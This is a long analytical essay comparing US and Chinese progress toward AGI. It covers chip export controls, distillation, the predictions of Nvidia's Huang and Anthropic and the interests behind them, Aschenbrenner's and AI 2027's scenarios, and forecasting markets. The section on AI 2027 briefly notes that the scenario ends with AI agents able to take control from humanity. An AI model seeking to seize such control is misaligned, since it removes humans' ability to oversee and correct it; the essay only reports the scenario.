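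Chinese models are some months behind American ones, while Chinese data centres are more than two years behind. The gap in models is smaller partly because of efficient engineering and distillation, and partly because Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which the export controls did not stop. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence before overseas data centres can give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

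Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Suppose each new Chinese model is three months behind American models at release. If releases are six months apart, the gap grows to nine months before the next model arrives and averages six. If they are a year apart, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. The new models might also be weaker, which would widen the gap further.

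Reuters also reported that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. The title of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* goes further than this evidence, which so far consists of one late model and one company's expectation about a complete loss of access. That loss may not happen, since the rule requires licences and doesn't ban all use. Chinese companies will also adapt. In the week after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models about three times its size. If that is true, it needs much less computing power to run than those models.

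### Why today's gap does not settle who reaches AGI first

If the best measurements are right, China is about six months behind the United States. The United States would then reach AGI six months earlier if both countries kept improving at the same pace and that improvement led to AGI, neither of which is safe to assume.

The gap has changed a lot in short periods. It was 14 months in May 2024, about four in July 2025 and more than eight by December 2025. Extending the trends is little help in predicting whether the gap will close, because the result depends on the index. Using the same model releases, scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch's.

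AGI may also need a method that nobody has found yet. Since OpenAI's o1 introduced long reasoning in September 2024, Epoch's best scores have risen by 14 points a year, while models without long reasoning improve by only 6. Nobody could have predicted this from a ranking made in August 2024. The next method could come from a university or a company that is behind today. American companies have better odds of finding it because they have more chips for experiments, but a lead in current models is only indirect evidence of who will find it.

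Copying American models can help a follower stay close at low cost, but it works less well for building the most advanced models, because an American model can't supply answers to problems it can't solve. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A company that copies other models can also do its own research afterwards. K3 beat every American model at front-end coding, where there was no better model left to copy. Distillation might let a Chinese company catch up for less money, leaving more for the experiments needed to get ahead. To build AGI first this way, the company would have to spend that money well and have enough chips.

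An overall score can also hide the lack of an ability that AGI needs. If the last obstacle to AGI is working unattended for weeks, or learning a new job from experience, the company that solves it first could build AGI first even if its models had been a few months behind on every index.

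## Predictions by companies with a stake in chip and AI policy

In November 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly predicted that China would win the AI race. Six months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the United States could be one to two years ahead by 2028 if its government tightened the controls on chips. Nvidia makes those chips and wants to sell more of them in China, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them. Each company accompanied its prediction with advice to the American government that would help its own business.

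### What Huang said

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang spoke to the Financial Times on 5 November 2025, on the sidelines of its London conference. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) quotes him as saying, "China is going to win the AI race." Later that day he sent Axios a softer statement: "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI." He added that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race* reports the later statement in the same words, from a post on X.

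The first wording comes only from the Financial Times, and CNBC could not verify it independently, according to a report that Newsio reposted as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang softens his 'China will win the AI race' remark* (2025). Retellings also changed the setting; for example, *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) says Huang told the conference itself. But Huang almost certainly said something close to the reported wording, because two days later he explained the remark instead of denying it. He said he had only meant to point out China's skill in AI (Wu, *Nvidia CEO says no plans to ship 'anything' to China in standoff*, Bloomberg).

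The softer statement is consistent with the prediction, because a country can be slightly behind now and still win later. "Nanoseconds" is a figure of speech. By Epoch AI's method, the best Chinese model was between six and seven months behind that day.

Huang has described China's position in many other ways:

- At the end of April 2025 he said that China was "not behind" the United States in AI, according to Newsio (2025).
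- A week before the Financial Times interview, he said that America could lose the race but that "we are well ahead today".
- In December 2025 he told an audience that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, while China's energy capacity was growing "straight up", as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, he said, "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road." He put the chance at "zero", in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

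These statements concern different subjects (models, chips, energy and the survival of American companies), so they contradict each other less than they seem to. But their tone changed with the policy under discussion. In November 2025 Huang was complaining about new American regulations, and his case was stronger if China seemed threatening. In July 2026 some Trump officials and American AI companies wanted to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Huang opposed that, which was easier to justify if China did not seem threatening.

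### Why Huang thought China could win

In the Financial Times interview, Huang gave two main reasons. American states were considering rules that could add up to "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidising electricity for companies that ran Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's.

Huang argues that if export controls keep Nvidia from selling in China, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei and other local makers. He predicts that those makers will use the money to improve their chips, programmers will learn to write software for them, and the makers will eventually compete with Nvidia worldwide. In October 2025, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

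Huang was still making this argument in December 2026, when he told Congress that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Huang had resigned as chief executive in November, although ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) still calls him chief executive.

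His evidence on energy is good, and even Anthropic lists cheap, abundant energy among China's strengths, but his evidence on talent is weaker. He has said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, but Graylin's similar figure is for researchers born and educated there, some of whom now work in California.

The evidence that controls will backfire is mixed. Chinese companies buy more Chinese chips when they can't get Nvidia's. But Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. The American government also couldn't restore Nvidia's sales by itself. When Huang spoke in November 2025, it already allowed Nvidia to sell its weaker H20 chip in China, but the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy it.

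Predicting that China will win also seems at odds with asking to sell it chips. If China has the energy, the researchers and the lighter rules, and lacks only chips, then selling it chips should help it build AGI first. Huang's advice makes sense only if the race is about whose technology the world uses, which seems to be what he meant, since he wanted the United States to win 80% of the global AI market. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", in a remark quoted by Transformer.

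A Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips is partly an American success in the race for market share, but the chips also make it a stronger rival in the race to AGI. Huang's prediction is therefore poor evidence that China will build AGI first, even if he was completely sincere.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, assumes that "transformative" AI will have arrived by 2028. Anthropic describes this as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Its argument goes roughly as follows:

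1. The political systems that produce the most capable AI will shape the rules for it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit, so democracies should lead.
2. Computing power is the most important ingredient, and China can't make enough of it. Huawei will produce only 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
3. Chinese companies stay close by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries, and distilling American models.
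4. If the United States and its allies close off these routes, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
5. A lead that long would let American companies take more care over safety and give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing.

In the first scenario, the American government does this. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China can't match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government doesn't act or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

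Anthropic asks for stricter and better-funded chip controls, action against distillation, and government support for exporting American AI. It also warns that calling the competition a "race" can suggest a finish line that doesn't exist, though it uses the word several times itself.

Much of the paper's evidence is sound. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The paper puts American models "at least several months" ahead, which fits the estimates that CAISI and Epoch AI published in the same month. Its Huawei figure implies that Nvidia produces 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, which is more favorable to China than the ratio of about 200 implied by Epoch AI's figure.

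Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private, but two months later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model.

### Where the 12 to 24 months come from

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at the most important number in the paper, a lead of 12 to 24 months. It does cite a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months. If total capacity grows at a similar rate, an elevenfold advantage equals about three and a half doublings, or two years of growth.

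But a two-year lead in chips needn't produce a two-year lead in models. American data centres are already about two years ahead, and American models aren't that far ahead. Anthropic would answer that smuggling, renting and distillation explain the difference. Closing them off could produce the lead it predicts if they explain nearly all of the difference, but the lead would be smaller if good engineering explains a lot of it. Nobody has measured how much each contributes well enough to know which is the case.

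The two scenarios also leave out half of the possibilities:

| | China stays close | The United States pulls far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States tightens controls | Huang's warning | Anthropic's first scenario |
| The United States doesn't | Anthropic's second scenario | neither company's prediction |

Anthropic discusses the possibility in the top left and finds little evidence for it. The possibility in the bottom right gets less attention, but it isn't absurd. If the Chinese government kept restricting imports of Nvidia's chips, as it did with the H200, China could fall further behind even if the US government took no action.

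Anthropic's prediction is still much easier to check than Huang's because it has a date and a number. One could take the best score of any American model in mid-2028 and see whether a Chinese model reaches it within 12 months. It is harder to judge whether the prediction's condition has been met. The United States has since restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, which is part of what Anthropic wanted, but if the lead is six months in 2028, Anthropic could say that the government hadn't done enough.

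### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI, with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks the paper treats a series of doubtful assumptions as settled.

Ding's best objection is about how quickly AI will affect national power. Anthropic writes that a government could put a new military capability into use in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI takes ten years to make a big difference, a lead of one or two years matters much less, and the risk that controls will push China to build its own chips matters more.

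Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. This is a good reason to question the second scenario, though cloud adoption may not be a reliable guide to AI adoption.

Ding is less fair about the date. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028. But Anthropic's paper is about what the world will look like in 2028, after such systems have arrived, so the two dates are compatible. Ding also jokes that AGI is always two years away from being two years away. The joke no longer works as an argument, because four months later Greg Brockman and Huang said AGI had arrived, though they may be wrong.

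A reader commenting under the article makes the stronger point that Ding's case depends on AI spreading like earlier technologies, and that he says little about what happens if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly. Ding responds to that possibility with an example from OpenAI, where three engineers using AI to write a whole product at one point spent every Friday cleaning up its bad code. The example shows how much reorganisation such work needed, but it comes from one small team at an early stage.

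### What each company stood to gain or lose

Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and expected it to grow by 50% a year. Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion in the quarter that ended just before his November 2025 remark, or $228 billion at a yearly rate, so full access to China might have raised its sales by around a fifth. Because of the export controls, Nvidia had already written off $4.5 billion of H20 chips meant for China in May 2025. It also faced $8 billion in lost sales, according to The Stack's *NVIDIA's Huang comes out swinging on US' China export controls*.

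Nvidia doesn't depend on China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. It forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). A forecast to investors is a better guide to what a company expects than an interview, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and fines.

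Huang's other requests would also help Nvidia. Fewer regulations and more electricity would mean more American data centres, which would need chips. Nvidia gains from most versions of the race, because Americans buy more chips when they fear China and may let Nvidia sell chips there if they no longer fear it.

Anthropic's gains are less direct but not small. Chip controls hold back competitors such as Moonshot, whose models cost less than Anthropic's. The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's models from imitation, and support for exports would help it find customers abroad. Anthropic sells no chips, so the controls it wants would cost it little.

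Anthropic is one of Nvidia's customers, so it takes some risk by annoying the company. When Anthropic called for tighter controls in 2025, Nvidia dismissed some of its stories about smuggling as "tall tales", according to Fortune. An Nvidia spokesperson said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". The later Supermicro charges make large-scale smuggling more believable, though they don't confirm those particular stories.

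### China in lobbying and advertising

Other American companies have used competition with China to argue for things much less related to China. Transformer's article gives the fullest account of this.

In March 2025 OpenAI answered the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a phrase quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The warning is a fair reading of the State Council's 2017 plan. According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data.

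China is more relevant to some of these proposals than to others. Data centres clearly affect which country has the best models. The copyright proposal might too, if Chinese companies train on copyrighted work without permission. But OpenAI would have wanted that change even if China had no AI industry, because newspapers and authors were suing it over its training data.

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website, stopsb1047.com, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

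To support the warning, the campaign needed to estimate how long the tests would take. If testing delays every American model by a month, but companies keep working on their next models during the tests, the American lead shrinks by one month in total, however many models they release. By Epoch AI's measure, that lead had reached 14 months in May 2024. The bill might have slowed companies in other ways, for example by making them more cautious about lawsuits, but its opponents would have had to show that these delays were long enough to matter.

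Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War," and included a code that linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and its head, Alexandr Wang, had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. If he meant all spending, the claim is very hard to reconcile with what companies in the two countries invest. If he meant military spending, much of which is secret, readers would need to know the source of the figure.

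The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements on Facebook and television in 2025 about an AI race with China. The group's name does not indicate its connection to Meta. Its head argued that uncoordinated state laws would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had made a similar argument in 2018, when he told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

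Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, Nvidia wants looser ones, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. All of them say their preferred policy would help America beat China. So even if they all believe there is a race, that belief can't determine which policy they prefer.

### Why a stake is a reason to check

The people who run these companies may well believe what they say. Someone who thinks AI will decide the balance of power has a good reason to start an AI company, in which case the belief comes before the financial interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warning about a race to AGI before he set up a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to keep promoting the idea, but his decision to start it also suggests that he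 believed what he wrote.

Companies also know things that outsiders don't. Nvidia sees which customers switch to Huawei, and Anthropic can see thousands of fake accounts collecting answers from its models. Both can judge the next few months better than most journalists, but they have no special insight into what the Chinese government will do.

Executives also sometimes argue for policies that would reduce their companies' short-term revenue. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although it could presumably have sold the model to many more customers. Huang thought this was too cautious and wanted the model available to everyone.

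The more a stake makes a speaker likely to say something even when it is false, the more it weakens the statement as evidence. For example, a reader might think there is a 30% chance that China will pull ahead, then hear a company head say that it will. If he would say so 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to 39%.

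If the statement would cost Huang money, he might make it 40% of the time when it's true and only 5% of the time when it's false. The chance that it's true would then rise to 77%. The chance would fall below the starting 30% only if he were more likely to make the statement when it's false, and few people behave that way. So Huang's predicting a Chinese victory isn't a good reason to conclude that America is winning.

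Some self-serving predictions come true, so they have to be judged on evidence rather than motive. When DeepSeek's R1 and later Kimi K3 led investors to sell Nvidia's shares, Huang said the investors had misunderstood, because cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. This prediction served Nvidia's interests, but the company's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 and grew by 20% in the quarter after K3's release. Huang was right about R1. The evidence on K3 is less certain, because customers had probably ordered many of those chips before it came out. Altman's 2017 claim about a secret Chinese project was just as useful to his company and seems to have been wrong.

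### Applying the test to critics and funders

Anthropic also argues from motives. It notes that the people in China who call export controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who probably want to influence American policy. That suspicion is fair, but Anthropic relies on Chinese executives who say they badly need American chips, and they have a motive as well. One of them dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient, which sounds like an appeal to Beijing to let more chips in. His statement about needing the chips may still be true, since admitting that the controls hurt also gives Washington a reason to keep them.

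Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's writer is a resident journalist. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which its former chief executive joined in 2025. It has funded work at CSET and RAND, another research organisation, whose ideas helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls.

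It's hard to say which way these ties would push the article. A funder worried about AI risk might like to see companies criticised for fighting safety rules. But the article also criticises the case for chip controls, which Anthropic and people close to the foundation have promoted, and names Amodei as a key figure in spreading that case. The writer and Transformer's editor also have a more straightforward interest in readers accepting the article's argument, because both worked on the paper behind it. Readers can check much of the argument without trusting either of them, for example by counting the references to China in OpenAI's submission.

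Ding also has a stake. He wrote a book arguing that technologies spread slowly, and Anthropic implies in its paper that AI won't. He suggests that few experts criticised the paper because many work for Anthropic or hope to, but he gives no evidence about anyone's reasons for keeping quiet. He also cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books to question its right to complain about distillation. The settlement may show that Anthropic is inconsistent, but it is irrelevant to how much Chinese companies gain from copying its models.

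Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, teaches at Peking University's law school. His article is a public argument about public documents, so its soundness doesn't depend on where he works, although an American company could use his employer to dismiss him. A better reason for caution is his evidence that technological leads don't last. He writes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but that figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, which relied on Arena's user votes, so it doesn't measure how many months ahead a country is.

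## Scenarios and probabilities of who will be first

People who say that one country will build AGI first rarely say how likely that is. The best-known writing about a race to AGI consists mostly of scenarios, which describe one way things could go, rather than forecasts, which give probabilities. Most published probabilities are for companies, not countries.

### Calculating the chance that China is first

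A forecaster has to estimate how far ahead the leading country is now, when AGI will arrive, and how much the lead could change before it does.

Suppose a forecaster expects the United States to be 7 months ahead when AGI arrives, and describes the uncertainty in that lead with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 4 months. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the lead will be between 3 and 11 months. If the lead is below zero, China is first. Zero is 7/4, or 1.75, standard deviations below the expected lead, and 4% of a bell curve lies below that point, so China's chance is 4%.

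In general, the chance is Φ(−*m*/*s*), where *m* is the expected lead, *s* is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Expected US lead | Standard deviation | Chance that China is first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 4% |
| 7 months | 8 months | 19% |
| 3 months | 8 months | 35% |

The first two rows have the same expected lead, but China's chance is almost five times as high in the second. Two people who agree about today's gap can therefore give very different odds if one is less sure that the gap will last.

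The arrival date matters because a lead has more time to change if AGI is further away. If the lead drifts at random, its standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so a standard deviation of 4 months after one year becomes 8 months after four years. A forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in one year or in four would average the first two rows, which gives China about a 12% chance of being first.

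A standard deviation of 4 months after one year may well be too small, given how much Epoch AI's measure of the gap moved between May 2024 and December 2025.

### Breakthroughs, theft and government action

Very large changes are extremely rare under a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for a field where one new method can change the ranking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will depend on a breakthrough that the two countries are equally likely to make first. China's chance then rises from 4% to about 9% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%), and more than half of the 9% comes from the breakthrough scenario.

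A pause could matter even more. If the American government made its companies stop for six months and Chinese companies continued, the expected American lead would fall from 7 months to 1, and China's chance of being first would rise from 4% to 40%. The Chinese government can also lengthen the American lead, and may have done so by restricting imports of Nvidia's chips.

Chinese spies could eliminate any American lead at once by copying the best American model, but that would only bring China level. To build AGI first, Chinese companies would then have to improve the model faster than American companies did, probably with fewer chips.

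Even the starting point is uncertain because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. The calculation also assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI and that everyone will agree when it has happened. It is still useful because a forecaster who uses it has to say which number they are unsure about.

### Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness*

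Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*, covers China in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. He writes that "The US has a lead" and that Chinese models at best match those of second-tier American laboratories. He cites, for example, the Chinese model Yi-Large, which reached the level of GPT-4 in users' votes, but more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

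He thought China could still catch up by building more data centres than the United States and stealing its algorithms. China could already make chips of an older design, which he considered good enough, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American companies to have much better algorithms, worth perhaps ten times as much computing power, but thought their security was so poor that China could steal them. He wrote that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

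This is an argument about what China could do, and Aschenbrenner gives no probability that it will be first. He admits he doesn't know the Chinese government's intentions. He wants Americans to assume China will make an all-out effort, the same kind of precaution Michael Kuiken urged on the congressional commission.

Some of the argument can now be checked:

- The 12 to 24 months ended in June 2026. A successful theft might stay secret, so outsiders can't say whether this warning came true.
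- He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. In China, chips are still the main constraint, though he was looking "a few years" ahead and may yet be right.
- He expected open models to fade, and they didn't.

The last of these is the only one of Aschenbrenner's predictions that *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks as wrong. It rates three others as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The miss affects his argument about China, because he expected China to match American models by stealing closely guarded methods, but Chinese companies have published open models only months behind the leaders. If they managed this mainly through their own research and distillation, tighter security at American laboratories would slow them less than he hoped. A commenter on *How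 did Leo do?*, Jamie Harris's evaluation of the manifesto, thought Aschenbrenner had done very well overall, "besides perhaps the important China race dynamic".

### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing capacity for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind. China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research and gathers chips beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that this lets China maintain "near-parity". AI passes the human level in mid-2027, while OpenBrain is still ahead.

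The writers reached this by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", starting from the present. They started over many times until they found the story plausible. They also interviewed experts and extended existing trends, and they admit that "much of this is guesswork". They first finished an ending in which the race continues, then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from the same story.

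To estimate the gap, they compared the release dates of DeepSeek's R1 and the full version of OpenAI's o1, which came out about a month earlier. They thought the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 for some time before releasing o1. This was a sensible correction to early 2025 headlines.

Enough time has passed to compare parts of the story with events:

| In the story | What had happened by December 2026 |
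|---|---|
| OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of other American companies in late 2025 | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart, by the writers' own estimate |
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Most broad estimates were four to nine months |
| China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | Chinese companies were still competing, with no public sign of a merger |
| China's central site has the capacity of 2 million H100 chips by February 2027 | Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest, had the capacity of 81,000 |
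| China steals the leading American model in February 2027 | Not yet due |

"AI 2027" was right about the gap between American and Chinese models, but so far looks wrong about how the Chinese government would respond. The predicted response matters a great deal to the story because it gives DeepCent enough chips to use the stolen model.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed the first year of its own scenario. It found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, it had expected AI to score 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The Chinese part of the scenario doesn't really start until mid-2026, so the 65% figure almost entirely reflects how fast AI is improving, not which country is ahead.

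For a forecast about countries, the narrow gap between American companies matters more than which of them leads. If several are within two months of each other, China has to overtake all of them, and a mistake by one won't end the United States' lead. A reader commenting on the assessment complained that the team hadn't said which company was in the lead, and doubted that any was.

### A report that assumes AGI

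*Superpowers and AGI*, written by Jacob Stokes for CNAS in August 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and doesn't predict whether or when it will arrive. Stokes uses what he calls "informed speculation" to work out what the two governments might do. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it.

In Stokes's account, either the United States or China could be first, and he gives no odds. He recommends that the American government practise deciding when to intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. A government can sensibly prepare for something it considers unlikely, so these recommendations aren't evidence that he expects China to be first.

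Stokes thinks AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. In *AI 2027*, China's leader had fully committed himself by the time Stokes was writing. If Stokes is right, that part of the scenario is at least behind schedule.

### How a scenario turns into a forecast

A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges this trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that working through specific hypotheses is worthwhile even when a particular one is unlikely. The story's overall timing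 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so even he thought a later date was about as likely as not.

Other people's descriptions of *AI 2027* leave out many of its caveats. The magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), calls it "a detailed, narrative prediction" that ends with AI agents able to take control from humanity. A reader could easily conclude that the writers expected exactly these events. The scholars Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly write that the scenario predicts a race between the United States and China, though they correctly add that it doesn't endorse one.

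A reporter could easily go one step further and write "Experts predict China will steal America's best AI in 2027". This invented headline uses only details from the story, but it presents one event in a possible future as something the writers expect.

The dates also caused confusion. After several news articles about the team's newer forecasts, its members published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) to correct "common misunderstandings". Their estimates had shifted gradually, not dramatically. They also changed their public forecasting tool to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI to take over all coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Someone who compared a story set in 2027 with Lifland's date would think the team had postponed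 its forecast by several years, but part of that gap came from the difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts.

The writers are partly to blame when journalists call the story a prediction. They put a year in the title, mixed real forecasts into the footnotes and later graded the story as a set of predictions. The grading is useful, but it makes the journalists' description harder to object to.

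### Forecasting sites, betting markets and surveys

Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their forecasts, has the closest thing to a direct forecast. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025. At an early count, 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%.

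By mid-2026, 78 people had taken part. The probabilities were 33.1% for Alphabet, 26.4% for Anthropic, 21.6% for OpenAI and 10.5% for "Other", according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*. Two other options shared the rest.

These figures imply a rough forecast by country. The three named companies are American-owned and together have 81.1%, which leaves at most 18.9% for China. Other American companies presumably account for some of that remainder, so the forecasters' implied chance for China is probably a good deal lower.

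In 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that a government project builds the first AGI and an 87% chance that a for-profit company does. Their median date for an AGI project like the Manhattan or Apollo project was February 2028. The question about who will be first had 98 forecasters, while about 1,900 had forecast when AGI will arrive. The median forecast for its arrival was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

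The Information reported that two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, also had Google DeepMind as the favourite. At least one Manifold market is about countries, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* In 2025 its 24 traders gave the United States 38% and China 22%. But the winner is the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate above 30%, which needn't be the country that built AGI. Growth that fast needn't have much to do with AI either, since the American economy exceeded that rate in the third quarter of 2020, as it reopened after pandemic lockdowns.

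Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a market on whether a Chinese company will top Arena's text ranking by the end of 2026. In June, prices implied a chance of about 6% to 8%, according to Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*. The market had 195 traders and a total volume of only $25,000. Its rules name eleven Chinese companies, explain how to treat others, and exclude ties. The question is well written, but Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes, which are a poor measure of AGI.

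Expert surveys mostly concern when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but this doesn't indicate which country would get there first. Participants at a conference described in Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) also criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined.

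There are few public forecasts of which country will build AGI first, and none of those described here has both a clear definition of AGI and many forecasters.

### Why the question is hard to write

A question needs resolution criteria that a stranger could apply, and here almost every word causes trouble.

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* is an example of a forecast that is easy to misread. It resolves as "yes" if *either* country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so its 60% is the chance that one of them makes an announcement. Someone who reads only the title can't tell which country the number favours. Only three people had traded on it.

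Under the rules, a credible announcement from a major research organisation also counts, even if scientists dispute it. Zhu Songchun called his simulated child the first AGI agent, which might qualify, depending on when he said it and whether the person running the market found the claim credible. Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived might qualify too, although Nvidia had not built the model he was talking about.

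The RAND Forecasting Initiative set careful, detailed rules for its question on whether any national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that its own country had achieved AGI. The rules exclude officials speaking personally, remarks such as "this is practically AGI", and governments talking about another country's success. They also exclude declarations that use the word "superintelligence" without mentioning AGI, which was wise because Trump later began using that word for AI in general. But a declaration is still different from achieving AGI, since a government might announce AGI for prestige without having it, or build it and not announce it.

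Forecasting questions also need rules about ownership. In Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, Anthropic would still win if Meta bought it, provided Anthropic led the research. If Stanford University built AGI with Google's money, universities would win. The winner is whoever reveals AGI first, so a company that kept its system secret could lose to one that built AGI a year later. A question about countries would need similar rules for a British laboratory with an American owner, or a Chinese model built on an American one.

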